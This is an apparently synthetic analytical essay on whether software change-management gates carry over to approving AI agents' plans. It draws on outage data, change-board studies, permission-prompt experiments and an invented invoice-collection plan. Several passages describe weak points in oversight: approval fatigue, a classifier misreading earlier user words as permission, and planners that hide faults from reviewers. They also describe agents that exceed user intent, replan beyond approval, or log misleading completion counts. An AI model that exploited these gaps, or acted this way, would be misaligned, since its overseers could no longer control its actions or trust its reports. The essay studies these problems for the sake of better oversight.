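# Where software change management fails as a model for gating AI-generated plans

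## How software changes are gated, and what it means to gate a plan the same way

Software change management is the set of practices engineering teams use to alter a running system without breaking it. A change is a new version of code, configuration or data. Before it reaches the whole system, it has to pass several gates, points at which it stops until a person or an automatic check lets it continue. Colleagues review the change, and automated tests check it. The team then releases it to a small part of the service and uses monitoring to compare that part with the rest. The team extends the change to the rest of the service if the comparison looks good and removes it otherwise.

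AI systems now write plans as well as code. A plan is a proposed series of actions that an AI system submits for approval before anyone carries it out. It may be carried out by people or by software agents, which are programs built on an AI model that can use tools such as a database or an email account. In January 2026, Computer Weekly reported on new Singaporean guidance for such agents and described systems that update customer databases and process payments without direct human intervention. Plans can go wrong much as software releases can, and a common proposal is to control them the same way: reviewing the plan, trying a small part of it, monitoring the metrics, and reversing it if they worsen. This practice has a long record in software, but whether that record carries over to plans depends on the assumptions behind the practice.

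### One change, from review to release

Suppose a developer rewrites the code that looks up prices in an online shop. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing business, described what would happen next in comments to the US standards institute NIST. The comments reprint an article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori.

The first gate is peer review, in which another member of the team that owns the service must read and approve the new code before it joins the main copy. The reviewer judges whether the code is correct and whether the team can release it safely, which depends on whether it has enough tests, monitoring would show a fault, and the team could remove it again. At AWS, no engineer has to look at the change after this review, because the remaining steps run automatically. Some organisations also require approval before release from a change advisory board, a committee outside the authoring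 team, though how much such boards catch is disputed.

Automated tests follow. Unit tests check small pieces of the code against simulated versions of the services it depends on. Integration tests run all of the code in an environment that imitates production, the live system that customers use. Integration tests for the price lookup would request a known product and check the price, then request a nonexistent product and check for an error.

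Next, the team releases the change to a few real customers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's guide to running reliable services, explains that tests alone are not enough because test environments never match production exactly and tests rarely cover every situation. So the team runs the new version on a small part of the service, called the canary, and keeps the old version on the rest, called the control. (AWS calls this stage "one-box", since the new code may run on a single machine, and lets it handle at most about a tenth of the requests in a region.) The control matters as much as the canary because it shows how the old version performs over the same period. Google warns against replacing the whole system and comparing it with its own past, because time is one of the largest sources of variation in any measurement, and Monday's results can differ from Sunday's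 even if the code hasn't changed.

The comparison uses health metrics, which show whether the system is working, such as the share of requests that fail or the time a request takes. Google advises teams to pick the few metrics, perhaps a dozen at most, that best track problems a user would notice, and to decide beforehand what values are acceptable. At AWS, an alarm monitors these metrics and triggers the response automatically, often before the engineer on call has begun to look.

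If no alarm sounds, the change goes out in waves of growing size, with a wait after each one to catch faults that take time to appear. A typical AWS pipeline waits at least an hour after the canary stage, at least twelve hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later wave. The whole process takes four or five business days.

If an alarm sounds, the system performs a rollback, which returns it to its state before the change. AWS does this by restoring the package of code that ran previously. Nobody can edit a package after it is built, and a checksum, a number computed from its contents, confirms that it is intact.

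An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period before the team slows or stops releases. A service that promises to answer 99.9% of requests has a budget of one failure per thousand requests. Google holds that perfect reliability is never the right target, so the aim is to use the budget well. A canary helps because a fault that reaches 5% of traffic uses 5% of the budget it would use if it reached all traffic. This accounting suits failed requests, which are numerous, similar and mostly forgotten after a retry. According to a footnote in Google's chapter, the analysis leaves out other kinds of incidents, such as data leaks.

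### Why teams go to this trouble

Most outages at Google began with a change the company made. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of the company's internal incident reports from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new program versions ("binary pushes") triggered 37% of outages and configuration pushes another 31%. Changes in user behaviour accounted for 9%, and hardware for 2%. These figures come from one company, and some are more than a decade old. They measure the share of outages that began with a change, not the share of changes that cause an outage. Still, they explain why a team would put its gates at the moment of change rather than, for example, spend the same effort on better hardware.

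More recent evidence comes from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web. Its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and again on 5 December for about 25 minutes, for 28% of the applications it serves. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to configuration changes, which skipped the gates that software releases had to pass. New versions of its software went first to employees, then to free users, then to growing shares of customers, and were automatically reversed if something looked wrong. Configuration changes went everywhere within seconds. One of the two that caused the outages was a routine automatic update, and the other was an urgent attempt to shield customers from a security flaw.

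This is the company's own diagnosis after the fact, and nobody can observe what would have happened with the gates in place, but it is about as close to a natural comparison as the subject offers. By May 2026, Cloudflare was using the same staged release for configuration changes to the products that handle customer traffic. It estimated that a repeat of the November change would now affect no more than a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. It had also added a newer kind of gate, in which AI reviewers read proposed code, flag departures from the company's engineering rules, and trigger an extra human review when they find one.

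### Approving an agent and approving its plans

Talk of putting AI agents "through change management" can refer to two quite different things, and much confusion follows from running them together.

The software sequence applies almost unaltered when a team gates a new version of an agent, such as one with an edited prompt (the standing instructions it works from), a different underlying model, or a new tool. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* tells teams to number and store every version of an agent's prompts, tool permissions and decision boundaries, to start a new version on 5 to 10% of traffic, and to extend it only when the quality metrics show no problems. It also recommends that teams be able to restore an earlier version in under five minutes, and that they restore one they have marked as known to be good, since the previous version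 may itself be an hour old and unproven. This sequence works because each agent version is a fixed configuration that handles many requests, and the team can count how they turn out.

A team may instead want to gate a plan that the agent proposes. The agent's version has not changed, but the plan is new. The agent composed it for one situation, and nobody had seen it when that version was tested.

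*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this distinction in theoretical terms, as the difference between executing a policy and generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a specified condition, executes a policy. It acts without supervision, but it follows a rule that was set in advance. An agent in the paper's sense works out its behaviour mostly at runtime. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes a similar point about testing: these systems produce new actions by reasoning towards a goal, so designers cannot list every action in advance. It adds that an agent whose memory persists between sessions may drift from the condition in which it was tested. Approving a version of an agent therefore does not amount to approving its plans.

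The version gate still helps control plans because tool permissions are part of the version. An agent that has no access to the payment system cannot carry out a plan that moves money. There is also no sharp line between changes and plans. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generation. If an agent proposes nearly the same reminder email every week, its owners can count results over hundreds of weeks and customers, and can in practice treat the email template as a change. Treating plans this way becomes harder as they become one of a kind.

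Official guidance already calls for both kinds of gate. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which the country's digital ministry, MDDI, summarises in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework calls for baseline testing of agents over their lifecycle, which is a gate on versions, and for significant checkpoints at which a human must approve what the agent does next, which is a gate on plans. In the stricter sense that matters for long plans, a checkpoint is a point fixed in advance at which execution stops and someone judges the plan again.

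### Separate roles for planning, judging and acting

Gating a plan only makes sense if the plan exists outside the system that will act on it. In 2023, Eric Drexler described an arrangement with this property, which he called the open agency model. He contrasted it with the older picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals, which both plans and acts, and whose plans may stay hidden inside it.

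In an open agency, several generative models each receive a goal as a prompt and produce plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the candidates. Agents with narrow tasks then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and schedules, while separate monitoring systems evaluate the results and guide revisions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement, specifies more clearly that humans choose the plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. He thinks the pattern suits large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug, but grants that a single agent may drive a car perfectly well.

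In this report, the planner writes a plan, the reviewer judges it and the executor carries it out. Drexler says his architecture describes roles and relationships but leaves open which systems fill them, so copies of one model could fill two or all three roles. He presumably keeps asking for *diverse* planners and critics because copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots.

Systems have begun to resemble this pattern. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes one in which the critics run on different models from the writers, and deterministic code works through a plan's steps in order without using a language model to choose the next one.

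The main gate in an open agency comes between choosing a plan and executing it, where code review sits for software, and there can be further gates between increments. These arrangements match rather well. Critics correspond to reviewers and tests, increments to a staged release, and monitoring systems to health metrics. They differ on rollback. When monitoring reveals a bad result, the agency revises the plan, but this changes only the remaining steps. Whatever the executor has already done stays done unless somebody can reverse it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay by Drexler, argues that trustworthy results come from the structure of tasks and oversight rather than from a guarantee on every component. Software engineers reason about their gates in much the same way, but their structure tolerates mistakes in large part because they can roll changes back.

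### The invoice plan

An invented example will serve to make this concrete. A firm has 4,000 customers and too many unpaid invoices. It asks an AI system for a plan to collect the money, and the planner returns four steps:

1. Merge duplicate records among the 4,000 customers.
2. Email the 1,200 customers who are late in paying.
3. Cut payment terms from 60 days to 30.
4. Pass 150 accounts to a debt collector.

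The plan includes its own measure of success, the cash collected within 30 days. A finance manager reads and approves the plan, and software agents with access to the customer database and the email system carry it out.

Each of these steps is ordinary, and a hurried reviewer would find little to object to. But the measure leaves out the harm the plan does to customer retention. Some customers will resent the shorter terms or the collector's letter, pay without complaint, and leave when their contract comes up for renewal, which may be as much as a year later. In the first month the plan looks like a success, especially where the firm pressed its customers hardest.

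The steps also depend on each other. If the first step wrongly merges two customers with similar names, one customer's debts may end up on the other's account. The second step then sends a demand to a customer who owes nothing, and the fourth may send a collector after them. By the time the customer complains, the original mistake is several steps back.

Only part of the plan takes place inside a computer system. The firm can test the merge on a copy of the database and restore the original if the result is bad, so that step is effectively a software change. The firm cannot undo an email once someone has read it, but it can compensate with an apology or a credit. Compensation is a later action that, like a refund, offsets an effect nobody can undo. The firm may also be unable to compensate a customer who has already signed with a competitor. A step is irreversible if the firm can neither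 roll back its effects nor fully compensate for them. The plan as written does not identify which of its four steps, if any, are irreversible.

Google's chapter cautions that testing a billing system with artificial traffic may be dangerous, since the system might contact card providers and start charging real customers. This is an exception for a web service, but three out of four steps in the invoice plan have the same problem.

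### What the sequence takes for granted

Behind the software sequence stand six assumptions. Engineers seldom state them, because in their own setting they usually hold well enough.

1. Review catches bad changes. Google recommends small, self-contained changes, and a code reviewer at AWS also has tests to examine. The manager who reads the invoice plan has four short instructions in English, and their consequences depend on facts about thousands of customers that are nowhere on the page.

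2. The thing that runs is the thing the reviewer approved. AWS can check this with a checksum. But "merge duplicate records" leaves the executor to decide what counts as a duplicate, and nobody has approved that decision.

3. The author is not working against the review. The sample checklist that AWS prints asks developers whether they wrote new tests and whether existing monitoring covers the change, and the procedure relies to some degree on honest answers from colleagues. A planner that its makers have optimised to win approval, or to raise cash collected, may turn out plans that look better than they are, whether or not anything in it deserves the name of intent.

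4. A small part stands for the whole. Google notes that the more alike the requests are, the less traffic a canary needs. Requests for a price are very much alike. Among 1,200 late payers there may be a handful who bring in most of the firm's income, and a trial on 60 customers could easily miss all of them.

5. Harm shows quickly, in metrics the team already has. The waits in an AWS release add up to days. The invoice plan reports after 30 days, on a metric that rises while the harm builds up, and the renewals that would reveal the harm fall up to eleven months later still.

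6. The team can undo the effects. AWS's checklist asks, as its last question, whether the team can roll the change back without any issues after release. For code the answer is normally yes, and a developer who has to answer no has an incentive to redesign the change until the answer improves.

These assumptions depend on each other. A software team can tolerate a mediocre review because a canary release may catch what the review missed, and it can tolerate a canary that breaks things because it can roll the change back. If a step's effects are permanent, a trial limits how many people it hurts but doesn't undo the harm to them. If the harm also takes a year to appear, the trial ends long before anyone can learn from it, and the firm's only remaining check is the manager's reading of four lines of text.

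## How much approval before execution catches

If one person's reading is the only check on a plan, it matters how much that reading catches. Software offers evidence on this because companies record both the changes they approve and the incidents that follow. Those records suggest that approval is one of the weaker gates in the software sequence, and that teams have managed with it because other gates come after it.

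### Change boards at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority collected data from 23 financial firms on more than one million changes they made to their live systems in 2019. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 that the firms classed as major.

Major changes usually need approval from a change advisory board, so the changes that failed most often had also received the most scrutiny. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards perform a "flight control" role, presumably meaning that they keep changes from conflicting with each other and leave others to judge whether each one is sound.

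These figures do not show that boards are useless, because nobody knows what the failure rate would have been without one. Firms call a change major because it is risky, and participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the higher failure rate of major changes on their complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

The approval rate doesn't establish what share of bad changes a board catches either. Suppose a board sees 100 major changes and approves 90, of which 3.8%, or between three and four, go wrong. The board caught about three quarters of the bad changes if all ten it rejected would have failed, and none if all ten were harmless. The published figures fit both cases. If a board rejected nothing, its votes stopped no bad changes, though the prospect of facing it may have made some authors prepare better.

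Firms rush emergency changes through and shorten some of the usual checks, so these changes offer a rough test of how many failures the checks prevent. Of the 33,000 emergency changes in the sample, 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly below the average. If the checks prevented many failures, we would expect a higher rate. But the FCA cautions that staff may have recorded some failures under the incident that was already open. It also thinks people may take more care in an emergency.

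The review's evidence on formality is mixed. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that released smaller changes more often also did better, which supports the engineers' side of the argument. But firms that described more of their work as DevOps, which merges development with operations and relies heavily on automation, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive. With 23 firms, any of these patterns could have another cause, such as the age of a firm's systems, which was also associated with failure.

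### External approval and peer review

DORA is a Google research programme that surveys people who work in software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* found no evidence that a smaller share of changes failed when an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager, had to formally approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be among the low performers.

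The proposed explanation is that each approval adds delay, so teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which have more in them that can go wrong. The survey data supported this hypothesis, and DORA warns that organisations make matters worse when they respond to bad releases by adding approvals.

DORA's guidance recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is developing it, with automated tests and monitoring to catch bad changes early. Peer review also satisfies the common regulatory rule that nobody may approve their own work. Teams can add automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. The change advisory board still coordinates teams and settles business trade-offs, but it no longer examines individual changes, partly because people so far removed from a change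 may not understand what it will do.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this research. The measure of performance includes speed as well as stability, so a slow approval step lowers the score almost by definition. The finding about failed changes is more interesting, but causation could run the other way. If organisations add approvals after bad releases, boards will be common where failures were already common, and a board that helped a little could look as if it did nothing. The report also says earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which, read literally, means fewer failures and contradicts the report's own argument. This is probably a slip, since the next paragraph reports no such benefit and calls that result consistent with the earlier work.

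Other surveys found much the same. *The New Change Management*, a post by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability or the failure rate, while effective change management correlated strongly with availability. Forrester also notes, fairly, that DORA's research concerns where approval should sit and doesn't show that firms can do without a change process. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* associates the most effective change management with more automation and less manual approval, though both companies sell automation. These surveys share a weakness, so they can't correct each other, but it is telling that none of them found the benefit boards exist to provide.

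The finance manager who reads the invoice plan is in much the same position as a board. The manager sees the whole plan at once, shortly before it runs, without the customer records open. The kind of peer reviewer DORA recommends would be someone like the credit controller, who knows that two customers with nearly the same name are different companies.

### Approval rate and catch rate

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be careless, or may be reviewing the work of careful people. People who know a reviewer will read their work tend to fix its faults first, and some never submit their worst ideas. Telling careful review from careless review requires the catch rate, the share of bad items that the reviewer rejects.

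Suppose 1,000 changes are reviewed and 16 of them are bad, a proportion taken from the FCA's incident rate. Two reviewers each approve 970 and reject 30, but one reads every change carefully and the other rejects changes more or less at random.

| | Careful: approved | Careful: rejected | Careless: approved | Careless: rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 bad changes | 2 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 984 good changes | 968 | 16 | 955 | 29 |
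| All 1,000 changes | 970 | 30 | 970 | 30 |

When bad changes are rare, readers can learn almost nothing about the quality of review from the approval rate. The careful and careless reviewers both approve 97% of changes, but the careful one catches 14 of the 16 bad changes (87.5%) and the careless one catches 1 (about 6%). A perfect reviewer would approve 98.4% of these changes and a reviewer who never opened one would approve 100%, a difference of less than two percentage points.

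The catch rate is also harder to obtain. A firm eventually learns about many of the bad changes it approved, because they cause incidents, but it never learns whether the changes it rejected would have failed. It can therefore measure the catch rate only with items already known to be bad, usually by planting some and counting how many the reviewers stop. The test also needs good items, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

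### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Someone has now run such a test on people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In its original mode, it asks permission before many of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone proves little, since most of the actions are probably harmless.

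The same post describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

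It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. Using both checks would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. In the example of 1,000 changes, reviewers with the testers' catch rate would stop two of the 16 bad ones.

The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts closely after answering many of them. Some of the decline may instead be because the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt were quick clickers from the start. The post does not separate the two explanations.

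Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to the product, so the results deserve some suspicion. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer looking after a real customer database might read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. The comparison is also incomplete because the post does not say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test.

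An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures for the other half, though from different data. A version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the team examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite shared history. Anthropic concludes that the classifier is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August post repeats this advice.

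The same confusion could easily arise with the invoice plan. Once the manager has approved "merge duplicate records", a classifier could classify an agent's merge as permitted even when it is doubtful that the two records are duplicates. A vague approval can fail to catch anything itself and also weaken the later checks.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a smaller, non-commercial experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action separately stopped about 60% of those 7, far more than Anthropic's testers did. An automated reviewer did no better than these participants.

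Several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in this study were bad, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants had also judged some examples beforehand, and there were only 18 actions in all. People seem able to recognise unwanted actions when they are fairly common, but seem to stop looking when they are rare, as they are in most real work. Even with bad actions this common, Yan's participants let two out of five through.

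Yan also had a third group write standing rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions when the actions came up. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133. The share of unwanted actions this group stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group with no rules.

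Expertise doesn't obviously help. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample is not representative and the answers are self-reported, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness. A command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so careful code review afterwards would not reveal it.

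Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

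Many Claude Code users also avoid permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permissions altogether, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

Approval may even do some harm when the approver misses an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking the work of computer-using agents and found that participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent had done the job correctly. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. A manager who reads a plan and misses its fault may then watch the execution less closely than one who never read it.

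### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, against 3% of individual prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, and it may be right. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. A prompt interrupts work in progress with a line of code, and the user usually wants the work to continue.

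But the 39% rejection rate, like an approval rate, does not show how many harmful plans people catch. Plans may be worse than commands, since an agent that has misunderstood a request will show it first in the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also notes that some systems let users attach comments or modifications when they review a plan. A user who rejects a plan may therefore only want a small change, such as a different database. Anthropic does not say how much of the 39% was dangerous plans, misunderstandings or matters of taste, and its post reports no test of whether people catch faults planted in plans.

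Still, the gap is useful for deciding where to put a gate. People who reject two plans in five are at least exercising a choice, and rejecting a plan wastes the least work because nobody has acted on it yet. The same people exercise much less choice over action prompts. If the firm made its finance manager approve every outgoing message and every account passed to the collector, the invoice plan would generate 1,350 prompts, not counting merged records. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers had fallen to about 5% after 50 prompts.

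A sensible arrangement would be for a person to judge the plan as a whole, an automatic check to handle routine actions, and the person to review individually only the few actions whose consequences are serious and hard to reverse. If too many actions need individual review, the fatigue returns. In the invoice plan, the manager might approve the policy of using a debt collector and then separately review the few large accounts on the list.

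Approving a plan before execution catches some faults better than others. The manager can see from the text that 30-day terms are too harsh for this business, or that the firm shouldn't be using a debt collector at all, but not that record 2,117 and record 3,408 belong to different companies. The agent may also not do what the plan says. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action described and the one carried out. And a planner that has learned what reviewers like may write a plan that hides its faults.

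### More work than reviewers can read

Even good reviewers can't catch problems in a plan they don't have time to read. AI systems make this more likely because they speed up writing far more than reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months at a software company, during which its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (code changes submitted for review).

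By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment.

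In absolute terms, for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, and the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99. On the same scale, reviews with comments rose from 39 to about 65, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout, and absorbed the extra load by approving more pull requests without comment. The company seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention for review, which it spread over more pull requests.

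A gate's overall catch rate is the share of items that someone really examines multiplied by the catch rate among those items. If commented reviews caught half of all bad changes and silent approvals caught none, the human gate at this company would have gone from catching nearly 20% of bad changes to catching about 10%, without any reviewer becoming less skilled. (The assumption is crude, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say.)

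Automated review replaced much of the human review, with the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rising from about 19% to 84%. Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They say they cannot rule out some harm to quality, because reversals and follow-up fixes are short-term measures that miss defects and maintenance problems. The results could also be read as good news about automated reviewers, or as further evidence that the human reviews had not been catching much, but those readings go further than the paper does. The data come from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusual enthusiasm for them.

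Plans are likely to strain reviewers more than code does. To judge the invoice plan properly, the manager would have to look up who the 1,200 late payers are, which of them matter most, and why they are late. That could take most of a day, while the planner can produce another version in a minute. If users reject 39% of plans and each revision has the same chance of rejection, a firm needs about 1.6 reviews for every plan it approves, so reviewing plans closely enough to make the gate worthwhile takes a lot of reviewers' time.

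A second model can reduce the number of plans people have to read by discarding weak ones first, as the critics do in Drexler's open agency. To learn how many bad plans it lets through, someone would have to plant some among the good ones.

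## Whether the approved plan is what gets done and reported

A manager who approves the invoice plan approves four lines of text, which the executor then turns into emails to customers, new payment terms and calls from a debt collector. The approval controls these events only if the executor does what the text describes, and the manager can tell whether it did only if someone reports the results accurately. Software tools handle much of this, so engineers seldom have to think about it. With plans, the content can change at three points: when the executor turns the plan into actions, when it or another system records those actions, and when someone summarizes the record. These changes can happen even if the planner isn't deliberately shaping the evidence to mislead its reviewer.

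### How software ties approval to execution

A code reviewer reads a diff, which lists the exact lines the author removed and added. Applying the diff to the old version always produces the same new version, so the reviewer has read the change itself. The author may also describe the change in a note, but a bad description doesn't alter the code that runs.

A build then turns the source code into the program that machines run. In a reproducible build, anyone using the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can therefore rebuild the program and confirm that the company is running what its engineers reviewed. Many teams don't use reproducible builds and rely on a checksum instead, as AWS does.

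Evidence about how a change performs comes from systems that the change's author usually did not write. When the new price lookup fails, the server handling the request counts the failure, even if the developer believes the code works.

A reviewer of a software change approves instructions, but their effect also depends on the data they run on, which may change after approval. Colleagues may also merge other changes into the main copy while a change waits for review. Careful teams retest the combined version, and code-hosting services can cancel an approval automatically when the author adds more code. Tools can detect much of what has changed since approval because they can check whether each line of code matches the approved one. No tool can make that comparison between an AI's plan to "email the 1,200 customers who are late in paying" and the 1,200 emails it sends.

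### From plan to action

The plan doesn't include the text of the email, so the executor has to write it. Many letters about overdue invoices end by mentioning lawyers, and an executor that has learned from them could easily write that the firm will begin legal proceedings unless it receives payment within seven days. This would still follow the plan, which requires an email to every customer on the list, even though the manager had pictured a friendly reminder.

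The third step has a similar gap. "Cut payment terms from 60 days to 30" leaves open whether the new terms apply to invoices the firm has already sent. If the executor decides they do, every customer with an unpaid invoice between 30 and 60 days old immediately becomes late, and some may be among the 150 accounts that go to the collector in step four.

Executors do seem to follow what a plan states explicitly. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested this on 160 simulated tasks, most of them customer service for a shop or an airline. In each task, the executor could look up two useful pieces of information, A and B, in either order. The researchers wrote pairs of plans that differed only in the phrase that set the priority. In one pair about hotels, a single word decided whether ratings or prices came first. They also ran each task without a plan. On the retail tasks, one of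 OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved as follows:

| Plan | Runs in which the executor chose A |
|---|---:|
| A first | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
| B first | 0.3% |

Changing the plan's priority from B to A raised the share choosing A by 90.6 percentage points. Removing the A-first plan lowered that share by only 6.0 points, because Luna usually chose A even without a plan. Going from no plan to a B-first plan lowered it by another 84.6 points. The "default trap" is to see only the 6.0-point drop and conclude that the executor hardly responds to plans.

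The more worrying result for anyone who approves plans is that the executor's default choice depended heavily on list order. In another 2,160 trials with three models, Li and colleagues reversed the list of a customer's orders or bookings. Without a plan, the share of runs in which the executor chose A fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. In Luna's retail runs, it fell from 96.7% to zero. When a plan set the priority, list order made almost no difference.

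If this carries over to other choices, a plan controls only what it mentions, and something as arbitrary as list order may determine the rest. For example, "Merge duplicate records" doesn't specify which of two records survives, and therefore which billing address and credit limit are kept. If the executor keeps whichever record the database lists first, these business decisions depend on sort order.

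The experiment made plans easy to follow, since executors could see the plan throughout and only had to choose what to look up. Even so, up to 18% of paired runs with the same plan and inputs ended differently, depending on the model and the tasks. Following the plan also did not reliably help. In 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points below the rate without one to 8.3 points above it, and none of the differences on the shop and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from chance.

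Ordinary checks that a step is complete can easily miss a change in its meaning. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered 100 software projects in five places each, so that the code no longer did what its documentation described. All 500 alterations passed the projects' existing tests, just as a check that every late payer received an email would pass the version with the legal threat. The researchers then gave AI monitors the documentation and the code, told them there were exactly five alterations, and asked them to find and explain each one. Across eight models, scores for understanding the alterations ranged from about 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1.

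### Changes after approval

The manager approves the invoice plan on Monday, and the executor is ready to send the emails on Thursday. By then, 60 of the 1,200 customers have paid and 45 others have fallen behind. The plan's wording could mean either Monday's list or any customer who is late when the emails go out, so the executor has to choose. Using the list would send a demand to 60 customers who owe nothing, while using the description would send one to 45 customers whom nobody had in mind when the plan was approved.

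Then 90 of the emails bounce. An executor whose goal is to collect cash will look for another way to reach these customers. It might phone them, write to someone else at the company, or add them to the collector's list, which would grow from 150 accounts to 240. An executor needs some ability to adapt to be of much use, and being able to revise the plan is a main reason for working in increments in Drexler's open agency. But each revision adds steps that nobody has approved, unless the new plan goes back through the gate.

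A measure of whether an agent kept to its plan may not reveal a departure from the approved version. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, developed mainly at the data company Snowflake, that scores a plan's quality separately from the agent's adherence to it. This is useful because an agent can follow a bad plan faithfully or abandon a good one. But the framework's definition of adherence covers replanned steps as well as the original ones. An executor that rewrote the invoice plan to send 240 accounts to the collector, and then sent them, could get full marks for adherence. This makes sense for debugging, the framework's purpose, but a firm that wants to enforce an approval has to compare the actions with the version the manager approved.

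Checking whether an agent followed the approved plan also requires a record of that plan. Two of the three datasets that Jia and colleagues used contained no explicit plan in the agents' logs, so they could not score adherence in those two. In the dataset that did contain plans, a set of AI judges, each looking for particular kinds of fault, found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked (95%). A single general-purpose judge found at most 154 (55%). Specialised judges look well worth using, although part of their advantage may come from having several judges that could each catch an error.

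### From action to record

The manager will probably learn what was done from a log that the executor wrote. One entry might be "Step 2, email late payers: complete, 1,200 sent". The executor counted the send commands it issued, so the 1,200 includes 90 emails that bounced. The entry also takes its label from the plan, so it would look the same whether the email was a friendly reminder or a legal threat.

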